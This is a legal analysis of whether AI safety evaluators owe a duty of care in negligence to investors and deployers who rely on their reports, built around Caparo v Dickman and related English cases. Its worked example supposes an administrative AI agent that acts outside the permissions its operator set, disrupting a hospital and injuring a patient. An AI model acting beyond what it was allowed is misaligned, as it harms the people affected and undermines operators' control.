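# Do AI safety evaluators owe a duty of care to those who rely on their reports? Caparo v Dickman and its limits

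## AI evaluators, the people who rely on them, and the law of negligence

An AI safety evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system somebody else has built, or reviews the builder's claims about its safety, and reports the result. The report may be called an audit, assessment, review or certificate. The developer (the company that builds the system) is usually the evaluator's client or host, but many of the people who act on the report are neither. An investor may read it before buying the developer's shares. A deployer, meaning a business or public body that uses the system, may read it before giving the system access to its records. These readers are relying parties, meaning those who act on the report but have no contract with the evaluator.

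A relying party who acts on a careless report can lose a great deal of money. In English law, the chance of recovering it from the evaluator depends mainly on whether the evaluator owed that party a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect a particular person from a particular kind of loss. The obvious precedent is a case about company audits, *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a company's auditor owed no duty of care to a takeover bidder who relied on accounts the auditor had checked for another purpose. No court, in England or elsewhere, appears to have ruled on whether an AI evaluator owes a duty to a relying party, so lawyers have to argue from cases about accountants, bankers and surveyors. How well those cases fit depends on what evaluators do and the terms on which they do it.

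### Who evaluates AI systems

Some evaluators are non-profit groups. METR, an American one, says its purpose is to "inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems". METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports, going back to March 2023, on what particular models can do by themselves. Developers took part in twelve. METR produced the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement, so it had no client for those. It accepts no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell the use of a model.

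METR also reviews risk reports, in which developers give their own view of the dangers their models pose. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff read a private version of the report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, along with other unpublished data. Such a review is probably the closest thing evaluators produce to a company audit, because the company writes the document and an outsider gives an opinion on it. In a model evaluation, the evaluator generates the findings.

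Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, and said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, though neither kind of funding yet exists for this purpose. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc adds that nobody has set standards for what an evaluator inside a developer may see or must report.

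Certifiers would be another type of commercial evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) surveys policy proposals, including several for "independent verification organizations", which would certify that a model meets a specific claim or requirement. The law in a few places already requires something similar. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, though the Center thinks its scope was too narrow to have much effect on how employers behave.

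Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models, and Anthropic expects the safeguards and evaluation methods the two develop together to inform how public bodies deploy Claude. Deployers are therefore among the people this work is meant to help, even if they never see a full report. Institutes in different countries also test models jointly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced the roles of all ten member institutes in the three joint exercises their international network has published. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis in a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves). Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. Anyone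 who lost money by relying on such a joint report would first have to work out which contributors had been careless.

Control over publication varies as much as funding does. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. A developer that can stop an unfavourable report will tend to allow only favourable ones to be published, and those who rely on them cannot tell whether others were withheld.

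### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies them with company equipment and a place to work. The company had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore meant to see the private material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

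According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can still redact material, on terms set out most clearly in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

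Work on that assessment started well before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

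An outside reader of such a report gets an expert's conclusion without much of the proof behind it. Because the reader cannot check the work, they have to rely more heavily on METR, which helps a negligence claim. But METR has told the reader that proof is missing, and a court might expect someone about to stake millions on the conclusion to take that warning seriously.

An evaluator can have a contract with a developer even when no fee is paid. Earlier in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. Those agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication, an arrangement that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes as a meaningful improvement. Evaluators and developers thus settle access, confidentiality and publication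 in documents that investors and deployers do not sign and rarely see.

Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these criteria, apart from the tokens and the borrowed desks, but Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with them.

### What would count as an audit

Evaluators use the word "audit" loosely, and much of the comparison with accountants depends on what it means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors include staff of METR and other evaluators, makes the fullest attempt to define it. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards,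 based on deep and secure access to non-public information. By "frontier" the paper means general-purpose systems that trail the best available ones by a year at most. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its computer security, governance and the models it uses only internally, and would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

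Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor depends more on what the company chooses to provide and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.

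- AAL-1 is, on their account in January 2026, the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more complete view of company-level risk. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 sits above what is technically and organisationally feasible at present, and they recommend pilots and research to bring it within reach.
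- AAL-4 is further off still. An auditor at this level could rule out materially significant deception by the company under audit.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which used staff interviews and internal data, seems to partly meet AAL-2, but the November assessment dealt with a single question and AAL-2 calls for a much broader assessment.

The levels bear fairly directly on negligence. An evaluator working at AAL-1 may reach a false conclusion because the developer misled it, and that by itself is not carelessness. The same error would be much harder to excuse in an evaluator that had promised AAL-4. The age of a report also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they want evaluators to state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which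 it lapses. An investor who relies on a six-month-old report about a model that the developer has since updated may be solely responsible for any resulting loss.

They also expect boards, executives and some regulators to receive the full report, and outsiders to receive a summary or a redacted version. They name users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable verification. This is a proposal for what auditing should become, so it cannot establish what any evaluator has agreed to do for anyone today.

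### An example

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator £200,000 to test whether an AI agent designed for administrative work in large organisations stays within its permissions, opening only the files and taking only the actions that its operator has allowed. The evaluator tests carelessly and wrongly reports that the agent does.

An investor reads the report and buys shares in the developer. When the fault becomes known, the share price collapses and the investor loses £20 million. A hospital also reads the report and deploys the agent, which then acts outside its permissions. The agent damages none of the hospital's property, but the disruption costs the hospital £4 million. One of the unauthorised actions also leads to the injury of a patient who has never heard of the evaluator.

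The investor's loss is a hundred times the evaluator's fee, and the hospital's is twenty times. All three might also sue the developer, and the hospital probably has a contract with it. They will seek damages from the evaluator if the developer's contracts cap what it has to pay, or if the developer is insolvent, in which case an evaluator with professional insurance may be the only defendant able to pay.

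### Why there is no claim in contract

If the developer had lost money through the careless test, it could sue on its contract with the evaluator, who will have promised, expressly or by implication, to use reasonable care and skill. The investor, the hospital and the patient have no such contract, and under the English doctrine of privity only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

Parliament loosened the rule in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to confer a benefit on the outsider and the parties did not intend to keep the right to themselves. The contract must also identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description. An evaluation agreement could give this right to "hospitals that deploy the agent". But commercial parties routinely exclude the Act, and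 an evaluator with a £200,000 fee has a strong reason to do so.

### The elements of negligence

That leaves negligence, which is part of tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. A claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and loss.

A claimant must first establish a duty of care, because without one there is no liability in negligence for even the grossest carelessness. Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person doing the same job. Courts can measure accountants against detailed auditing standards, but AI evaluators have few comparable standards, so a judge would have to learn from expert witnesses what a competent tester of agents would have done at the time. An evaluator can miss a fault without being negligent, since no finite set of tests covers everything an agent might do.

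To prove causation, the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. The investor must prove that it would not have invested had the report been accurate. The hospital must prove that it would have refused the agent or confined it more tightly. The patient must prove that an accurate report would have led the hospital to act differently. The loss must also be of a kind the law recognises and not too remote a consequence of the breach.

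In the example, the evaluator is assumed to have been careless, and causation will often be provable. The main difficulty is whether the evaluator owed a duty of care, which depends on the type of loss.

### Why courts treat lost money differently from injury

The duty of care for physical harm rests on *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). Mrs Donoghue alleged that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposing snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer in that position owes the consumer a duty of care. Since then, a person whose careless act foreseeably injures someone or damages their property has usually owed them a duty, even without a contract.

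Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The law of negligence generally imposes no duty to avoid causing it. *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how sharply courts can distinguish it from financial loss that results from property damage. Contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that supplied electricity to a steel factory. The factory had to remove metal from its furnace before it solidified, which damaged the metal and reduced its value by £368. It lost £400 of profit on that batch and a further £1,767 on four batches it could not process while the power was off. The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767. All three losses were equally foreseeable results of the cut cable, but the £1,767 did not result from any damage to the factory's property.

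One reason for the rule is the fear of indeterminate liability, meaning liability to an unknown number of people for unknown sums. Physical accidents tend to have natural limits, because a badly driven lorry can hit only so many people. A report on a website has no such limit, since ten thousand investors can read it without the evaluator knowing who they are or how much they are about to stake. Businesses can also protect themselves against financial loss by contract, by insurance or by making their own checks, which a patient in a hospital bed can hardly do. And a financial loss is often partly a transfer, whereas nobody gains from the patient's injury. Whoever sold the investor its shares at the inflated price kept some of the £20 million.

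Despite these reasons, the courts have never ruled out liability for economic loss altogether. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference about a client. The House of Lords accepted that someone who makes a careless statement can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, even where the only loss is financial, if their relationship is close enough. This is called liability for negligent misstatement. The bank escaped liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The Lords did not treat the fact that the reference was free as ruling out a duty, so an evaluator cannot assume that charging no fee protects it from liability.

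In the example, the investor and the hospital have both suffered pure economic loss through a careless statement, so each has to show that its relationship with the evaluator was close enough to create a duty of care. The patient starts from the more generous rule for physical injury. But because the evaluator neither built nor ran the agent, the patient would still have to persuade a court that someone who writes a careless report about a dangerous thing can owe the same duty as someone who makes it.

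## What Caparo v Dickman decided and why

The leading English case on how close that relationship must be began with the 1984 takeover of Fidelity Plc, which made and sold electrical equipment. Its shares traded on the London Stock Exchange at 143p on 1 March that year. A press release then warned that profits would fall well short of £2.2 million, the directors announced poor results in May, and by the start of June the price was 63p.

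The accounting firm Touche Ross had audited the accounts behind those results, which showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo Industries, another public company, bought its first 100,000 Fidelity shares on 8 June. Fidelity sent the audited accounts to its shareholders on 12 June. Caparo kept buying and held 29.9% of the company by 6 July. In September it bid for the rest, first at 120p a share and then at 125p. By late October it owned 91.8%, and it acquired the remaining shares compulsorily.

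Caparo later alleged that the accounts overvalued Fidelity's stock and set aside too little for after-sales credits. By Caparo's calculation, the £1.3 million profit should have been a loss of more than £400,000. It sued two of Fidelity's directors, Steven and Robert Dickman, for fraud, and Touche Ross for negligence. Caparo said it would have bid less, or not at all, if it had known the true figures.

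### What the courts assumed, and how each ruled

Before any trial of these allegations, a judge ordered the court to decide, as a preliminary issue, whether Touche Ross owed Caparo a duty of care as a potential investor or as an existing shareholder, assuming the facts Caparo relied on were true. If it owed no duty, a long trial about Fidelity's stock would serve no purpose.

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords assumed that Fidelity's auditors, Touche Ross, had been careless. It also assumed that they knew, or should have known, that Fidelity was vulnerable to a takeover and that a bidder would be likely to rely on the accounts. During the hearing Caparo asked to strengthen its case by alleging that such reliance was "highly probable", and Lord Bridge was willing to assume this too. But Lord Oliver would not assume that the auditors had certified the accounts for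 any purpose beyond the annual audit required by statute.

Caparo lost even though nearly everything except the purpose of the audit was in its favour. An investor who sues an AI evaluator cannot expect to win merely by proving that the evaluator knew investors would read its report.

Sir Neil Lawson, who tried the preliminary issue, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as a shareholder or as a potential investor. In *Caparo Industries Plc. v. Dickman and Others* (1988), all three Court of Appeal judges agreed that the auditors owed no duty to potential investors, but Lords Justices Bingham and Taylor held that they did owe one to each individual shareholder. That duty would have let Caparo recover its losses on shares it bought after Fidelity had registered it as a member. Lord Justice O'Connor dissented on the duty to shareholders. On 8 February 1990 all five judges in the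 House of Lords agreed with him and Sir Neil, so Caparo could recover nothing from the auditors.

### Why foreseeable loss was not enough

Caparo's best argument came from *Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1978), in which Lord Wilberforce proposed a two-stage test for all negligence claims. A court would first ask whether the parties were close enough for the defendant to contemplate that carelessness might harm the claimant. If they were, the defendant owed a duty unless there was good reason to deny or narrow it. Some judges read the first stage as requiring only foreseeability. On that reading Caparo had a strong case, since anyone who audits a company vulnerable to takeover can foresee that a bidder will study its accounts.

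The Lords had been retreating from *Anns* for several years, and in *Caparo* they rejected that reading of it. Lord Bridge named three requirements for a duty of care. The harm must be foreseeable. There must be proximity between the parties, meaning the close relationship that the law requires in addition to foreseeable loss. And it must be fair, just and reasonable for the court to impose the duty.

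Lord Oliver explained why foreseeability does little to limit liability for careless statements. Anyone who publishes a serious report can foresee that someone will act on it. If that were enough to create a duty of care, he thought, professionals would face "a limitless vista of uninsurable risk".

### What the audit was for

Proximity in Caparo's case depended on the purpose of the auditors' report, which the House of Lords looked for in the Companies Act 1985. The Act required auditors to report to a company's members on whether the accounts gave a true and fair view of its affairs. The company had to send every member a copy of the accounts at least 21 days before the general meeting, where the auditors' report had to be read aloud.

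In a large public company the shareholders are too many and too scattered to run the business, so they leave it to directors. At the annual meeting they can hold the directors to account by questioning the past year's management, voting on dividends and directors' pay, and replacing the board. They can do this properly only if the directors' figures are reliable. The Lords concluded that Parliament required an audit for this reason, and also to protect the company from undetected errors and wrongdoing. Lord Jauncey found nothing in the relevant part of the Act to suggest that shareholders received the accounts for any purpose except to exercise their rights as a class, and buying shares is an individual decision.

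Lord Justice Bingham had read the same provisions differently. He thought Parliament also wanted to strengthen confidence in shares as an investment by letting people make informed decisions, and he pointed out that published accounts reduce speculation based on rumour. His reading has considerable merit, because companies must file their accounts with a public registrar, where anyone can inspect them, and an annual meeting does not need a public file. Lord Oliver conceded that the Act gave accounts to people who could not vote at the meeting, such as debenture holders, who have lent the company money. But he answered that the Act still aimed to help people use the powers that came with their existing stake in the company, and he could not believe that Parliament also had market investors in mind.

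The Lords' view prevailed, but it was an interpretation of one statute about one type of report. No equivalent Act defines what an AI evaluation is for. A court would have to infer the purpose from the evaluator's contract with the developer, the wording of the report and the evaluator's public statements about its work, and it might well find a wider purpose than the Lords found in the Companies Act.

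### Statements in general circulation

Lord Bridge compared the auditors with defendants who had owed a duty in earlier cases. Each of those defendants knew what transaction the claimant was considering, that the information would reach the claimant, and that the claimant would very likely rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead. He thought the position was entirely different when a statement circulates generally and strangers may use it for purposes its maker has no particular reason to expect.

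He objected that a duty in that situation would expose the statement's maker to indeterminate liability, which he described in words from *Ultramares v Touche*, an American case about auditors. He also objected that it would give the world at large "a quite unwarranted entitlement to appropriate" the maker's expertise for its own ends. The second objection is broader because it applies even when only one stranger has relied on the statement and the loss is easy to calculate.

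Caparo's lawyers had replied that its claim was not indeterminate. Any one set of accounts would attract few takeover bidders, each could lose only what the shares fell by when the truth came out, and nobody could rely on the accounts once they were out of date. They also argued that an unwelcome bidder is unusually dependent on the auditor, because it has only the published accounts, while a company will show its private papers to a bidder it likes. And because flattering accounts seldom cost the company anything, a careless auditor who approved them might never face a claim.

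These are serious points, and the last seems to apply to AI evaluation too, because a developer has little reason to sue over a report that makes its model look safer than it is.

The Lords could find no principled way to distinguish Caparo from everyone else who had used the same accounts. If the auditors owed a duty to people buying shares, Lord Bridge could not see why they would not also owe one to banks lending the company money or merchants supplying it on credit. Lord Oliver saw no logical difference between a bidder for the whole company and an investor buying a few shares. The small investor may even have the better case, because they are less likely to make separate inquiries. Lord Bridge concluded that only Parliament could create such a wide duty.

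### From Candler to Hedley Byrne

The cases Lord Bridge used for comparison went back to 1888. In *Cann v Willson*, a valuer working for a borrower sent a valuation directly to the lender's agents to secure a loan. The property turned out to be worth too little to cover the debt, and the lender recovered its loss from the valuer. Five years later the Court of Appeal overruled that decision in *Le Lievre v Gould*. For the next seventy years English judges generally held that a professional who made a careless statement owed no duty to anyone outside the contract.

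Lord Justice Denning tried to change this in *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951). A company's managing director had asked its accountants to prepare accounts, and they knew he wanted to show the accounts to Mr Candler, a potential investor. Their clerk went through the figures with Candler. The accounts were carelessly prepared and misleading, and Candler lost the money he invested. The other two judges rejected his claim. Denning dissented, and he set limits on the duty by answering three questions.

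In Denning's view, the duty of care falls on people such as accountants, surveyors, valuers and analysts, whose occupation is to examine things and report on them, and on whose reports people other than their clients ordinarily rely. They owe it to their client and to any third person to whom they show the report or know the client is going to show it, but not to strangers to whom the client later passes it without their knowledge. The duty covers only transactions for which they knew the report was needed. Candler had invested £2,000 after seeing the accounts and another £200 two months after joining the company. Denning would have compensated him for the £2,000 but not the £200, because the accountants had only the first investment in mind.

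In *Hedley Byrne*, the case about the bank reference, the House of Lords approved this dissent, making Denning's limits part of English law. The case also widened those limits slightly, because the bank knew that somebody wanted to place advertising contracts worth £8,000 to £9,000 on its customer's behalf, but did not know who. Lord Oliver inferred from this that the maker of a statement need not know the reader's name, and that a court can attribute to the maker whatever a reasonable person in that position would have realised.

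Judges have disagreed about Denning's first question. In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid would have extended the duty beyond professional advisers to anyone who knows, or ought to know, that an inquirer is reasonably trusting them to take care. In 1971 a majority of the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, confined it to people in the business of giving such advice. Lord Oliver left the question open because auditing was plainly part of Touche Ross's business. The disagreement would probably not matter for AI evaluators either, because even a non-profit evaluator examines systems and reports on them as its regular work, and people other than the developer are supposed to rely on its findings.

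Several speeches in *Hedley Byrne* based the duty on a voluntary "assumption of responsibility", meaning conduct from which a court concludes that the maker of a statement accepted responsibility to the person relying on it. The judges in *Caparo* were wary of this phrase. Lord Oliver accepted it as a convenient description but thought it did not indicate when a court should draw that conclusion, and he set out to explain when it should.

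### Lord Oliver's four conditions

Lord Oliver deduced from the result in *Hedley Byrne* that the relationship between an "adviser" and an "advisee" is typically sufficient to give rise to a duty of care when four conditions hold. Here, the adviser is the evaluator and the advisee is the relying party.

1. **Known purpose.** When giving the advice, the adviser knows the purpose for which the advisee requires it. The purpose may be specific or described in general terms.
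2. **Known recipient.** The adviser knows that the advice will reach the advisee, individually or as a member of an ascertainable class, so that the advisee can use it for that purpose.
3. **Reliance without checking.** The adviser knows that the advisee is likely to act on the advice for that purpose without independent inquiry.
4. **Loss.** The advisee does act on the advice and suffers a loss as a result.

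In the first three conditions, knowledge includes what the adviser should have inferred as well as what they actually knew. An evaluator therefore cannot avoid a duty of care by deliberately not asking why a developer wants a report.

Lord Oliver added that the conditions were neither conclusive nor exclusive, so a claimant who satisfies all four might still lose and one who misses a condition might still win. Lord Bridge was slightly stricter on the third point, requiring that the claimant be "very likely" to rely on the statement, while Lord Oliver required only that reliance be likely. That difference could decide a case about a report that only some readers check.

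Caparo's claim failed on the first two conditions. The auditors, Touche Ross, knew of the statutory purpose and had not certified the accounts to help bidders price an offer. On the assumed facts, Caparo could satisfy the fourth condition and perhaps the third, but reliance and loss could not make up for the missing purpose.

### Why owning shares did not help Caparo

Caparo also argued that the auditors' report was addressed to shareholders, and that Caparo was a registered shareholder by the annual meeting on 4 July (though it sent nobody to the meeting). This argument had succeeded in the Court of Appeal.

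The House of Lords rejected this argument because of the scope of the duty, meaning the kinds of loss it protects against. Lord Bridge said that a court that finds a duty of care must also ask what kind of damage the defendant had to protect the claimant from. He reasoned that even if an auditor owed a duty to each shareholder, it could protect only the value of the shares that person already held. A shareholder who buys more shares is entering a separate transaction, in the same position as any member of the public. Denning had made a similar distinction between Candler's £2,000 and £200 investments.

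Caparo answered that if a careless audit made a company look worse than it was, a shareholder who sold too cheaply as a result should recover, and that a decision to buy is the same sort of investment decision as a decision to sell. Lord Bridge replied that the seller's loss would come from the report's effect on the market price, before the seller had decided anything, whereas a buyer's loss depends entirely on having relied on the report. This is not wholly convincing, because a shareholder who held on until the truth emerged might lose nothing, so the decision to sell matters too. Lord Oliver saw more force in a seller's claim than in a buyer's, but he left the point undecided.

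Lord Justice O'Connor's example, which Lord Oliver adopted, is more persuasive. A shareholder reads the accounts, buys more shares and shows the accounts to a friend, who owns none but makes a similar purchase. Both have used the same document for the same purpose and lost the same amount, but under the Court of Appeal's rule only the shareholder could recover. The rule would have divided Caparo's own purchases just as arbitrarily, separating those it made before its name went on the register from those it made after.

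The Lords thought shareholders were still protected, because the company can sue an auditor who carelessly fails to notice that a director is stealing, and any damages benefit all the shareholders together. But on this reasoning, someone who already owns shares in an AI developer and buys more after reading a careless evaluation would have no stronger claim against the evaluator than a first-time buyer.

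### When a bidder might succeed

The Lords left open whether other bidders might be owed a duty. Lord Roskill considered a would-be investor or "predator" who commissions a report for a purpose its maker knows. He thought that if the report is careless and the investor loses money by relying on it, it may not be difficult to conclude that the maker is liable. He warned against treating superficially similar cases alike and noted that the circumstances might justify a disclaimer. Lord Oliver expressed no view on accounts audited specifically for submission to a potential investor.

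Someone who commissions a report usually has a contract with its maker and may not need to sue in negligence. Lord Roskill's remark is more useful to an investor who did not commission the report but whose intended use of it was just as clear to its maker. If a developer tells an evaluator that it needs a report for the investors in its next funding round, those investors' position seems much closer to Mr Candler's than to Caparo's.

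An earlier takeover case shows where the Lords put the boundary. In *Scott Group v McFarlane* (1978), auditors in New Zealand missed that some of a group's assets had been counted twice, and a bidder overpaid for the company. Two of the three appeal judges held that the auditors owed the bidder a duty because a takeover was so probable. The bidder's claim still failed, because one of those two judges found that it had suffered no recoverable loss. The Lords preferred the view of the third judge, Richmond P., that auditors owe a duty only if they know that somebody needs the accounts for a particular type of transaction, which requires more than the general probability of a bid.

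In *JEB Fasteners v Marks, Bloom & Co* (1981), Mr Justice Woolf followed the majority in *Scott Group* and held that an English company's auditors owed a duty to the buyers who took it over. The buyers also lost, because the careless accounts had not caused them to go ahead with the takeover. In *Caparo*, Lord Bridge disagreed with Woolf's reasoning but suggested that the facts might have supported a duty, since the auditors actually knew why the buyers wanted the accounts. Lord Oliver quoted another judge's explanation that the auditors had impliedly confirmed the accounts directly to the buyers.

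That explanation could matter to evaluators. An evaluator that publicly releases a report may owe no duty of care to an investor who reads it a month later. But if the investor then describes a planned purchase and asks whether the findings still hold, and the evaluator carelessly says they do, that answer is a new statement to a known person for a known purpose.

### How courts read Caparo now

For many years after 1990, lawyers and judges commonly applied Lord Bridge's three ingredients to every kind of negligence claim as a "Caparo test", even though he had warned against this in the speech that set them out. He called proximity and fairness "little more than convenient labels" for the features of situations in which courts had found a duty. He wanted judges to develop new categories of negligence step by step, by analogy with established ones.

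The UK Supreme Court corrected the misreading in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer had knocked down Mrs Robinson, a 76-year-old passer-by. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, the trial judge found the officers negligent but immune from suit. The Court of Appeal then applied the supposed Caparo test and held that the officers owed her no duty.

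The Supreme Court allowed her appeal. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) summarises the decision as holding that it is "mistaken" to think that one Caparo test governs all negligence claims, or that a court imposes a duty only where it considers this fair, just and reasonable on the particular facts. Lord Reed gave the main judgment, with which Lady Hale and Lord Hodge agreed. Lords Mance and Hughes also found that the police owed a duty, but for different reasons. Goudkamp and Nolan (2023), in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, describe the majority as rejecting the decades-long search for a general formula by courts in the United Kingdom and parts of the Commonwealth. Where precedent settles whether a duty exists, a judge should follow it. In a new type of case, the judge looks for the closest analogies and considers whether a duty would be just and reasonable.

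*Robinson* left *Caparo*'s ruling on auditors intact. A takeover bidder who sued a company's auditor on the same facts would still lose, because the precedent is directly in point. *Robinson* matters more to AI evaluators, because no precedent settles their duties. Judges would have to choose among analogies that lead to different results. An evaluator might resemble an auditor whose accounts reach the stock market, a bank answering an inquiry about a customer, or the surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, who valued a house for a lender and owed a duty to the buyer. Because the case would be new, the evaluator could also argue that a duty would be unfair, an argument that *Robinson* largely removes from familiar cases.

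### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on AI harms

The most substantial recent guidance on how English judges might handle such a case is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Taskforce is a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Six barristers drafted this one, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, and the Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Judges may still give it some weight, since Burges Salmon, a law firm whose head of AI advice sat in the expert group, notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

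The Taskforce agrees with *Robinson* on method. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects judges to adapt existing doctrines to AI incrementally and by analogy. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's overall conclusion that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special liability regime.

The statement deals with negligent misstatement mainly in connection with false statements made by chatbots. A&O Shearman explain that a company may be liable where a chatbot's statement is made by or on behalf of a legal person, or where such a person adopts it. An AI system cannot itself be the defendant because, as Mishcon de Reya note, the Taskforce concluded in its draft that AI has no legal personality. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft also made liability for negligent misrepresentation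 depend on assumption of responsibility and reasonable reliance. *Hedley Byrne* and *Caparo* developed those ideas for human advisers, and the Taskforce was applying them to AI.

Evaluators raise a different problem, because their misstatements are about AI systems. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* lists subjects including negligence, negligent misstatement, causation, deceit and defamation, but not evaluators. Even if the Taskforce discusses them, they are not one of its main topics. One of its points could still affect evaluators, who increasingly use AI models to analyse test results. A model may produce a false finding that nobody notices. An evaluator that publishes the finding under its own name has adopted it, and could not avoid a claim by blaming the model.

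## Investors: what the report was for and whom it was meant to reach

An investor who sues an AI evaluator is in much the same position as Caparo, which invested in a company after reading a report about it and lost money when the report turned out to be wrong. To succeed, the investor must meet the two conditions that defeated Caparo, by showing that the evaluator knew what the report would be used for and who would receive it.

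### Finding the purpose of an evaluation

No statute sets the purpose of an AI evaluation the way the Companies Act set the purpose of Fidelity's audit, so the purpose can vary between engagements. To identify it, a court would look at the engagement terms, the evaluator's published aims and any law the developer was trying to comply with.

The engagement terms are usually the best evidence of whom the report was meant to reach, because the parties agreed them before anyone had lost money. A term stating that the report will help the developer's board decide whether to release a model suggests that it was not meant for investors, while permission to show it to people considering an investment suggests that it was. The evaluator's private intentions matter much less. The law firm HSF Kramer quotes Lord Hoffmann, who explained in a 2006 case about a bank that responsibility for a statement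 depends on what someone would reasonably infer from the defendant's conduct in all the circumstances. Testifying that it never thought about investors will not help an evaluator much if it discussed the developer's next funding round in its emails.

Investors seldom see these terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three gave details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and mostly for the people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison with the AI. The paper also scored how fully each report disclosed different aspects of the evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered but 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes who paid and how. These scores measure disclosure,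 so a well-run evaluation could still score badly. An investor may have to start a claim before finding out what the evaluator had agreed to do.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts about who uses these reports. They concluded that evaluators use them more than policymakers do. Report authors tend to assume a technical reader, while policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and often read only for the main points. The reports therefore do more to help other evaluators reproduce and improve tests than to shape policy.

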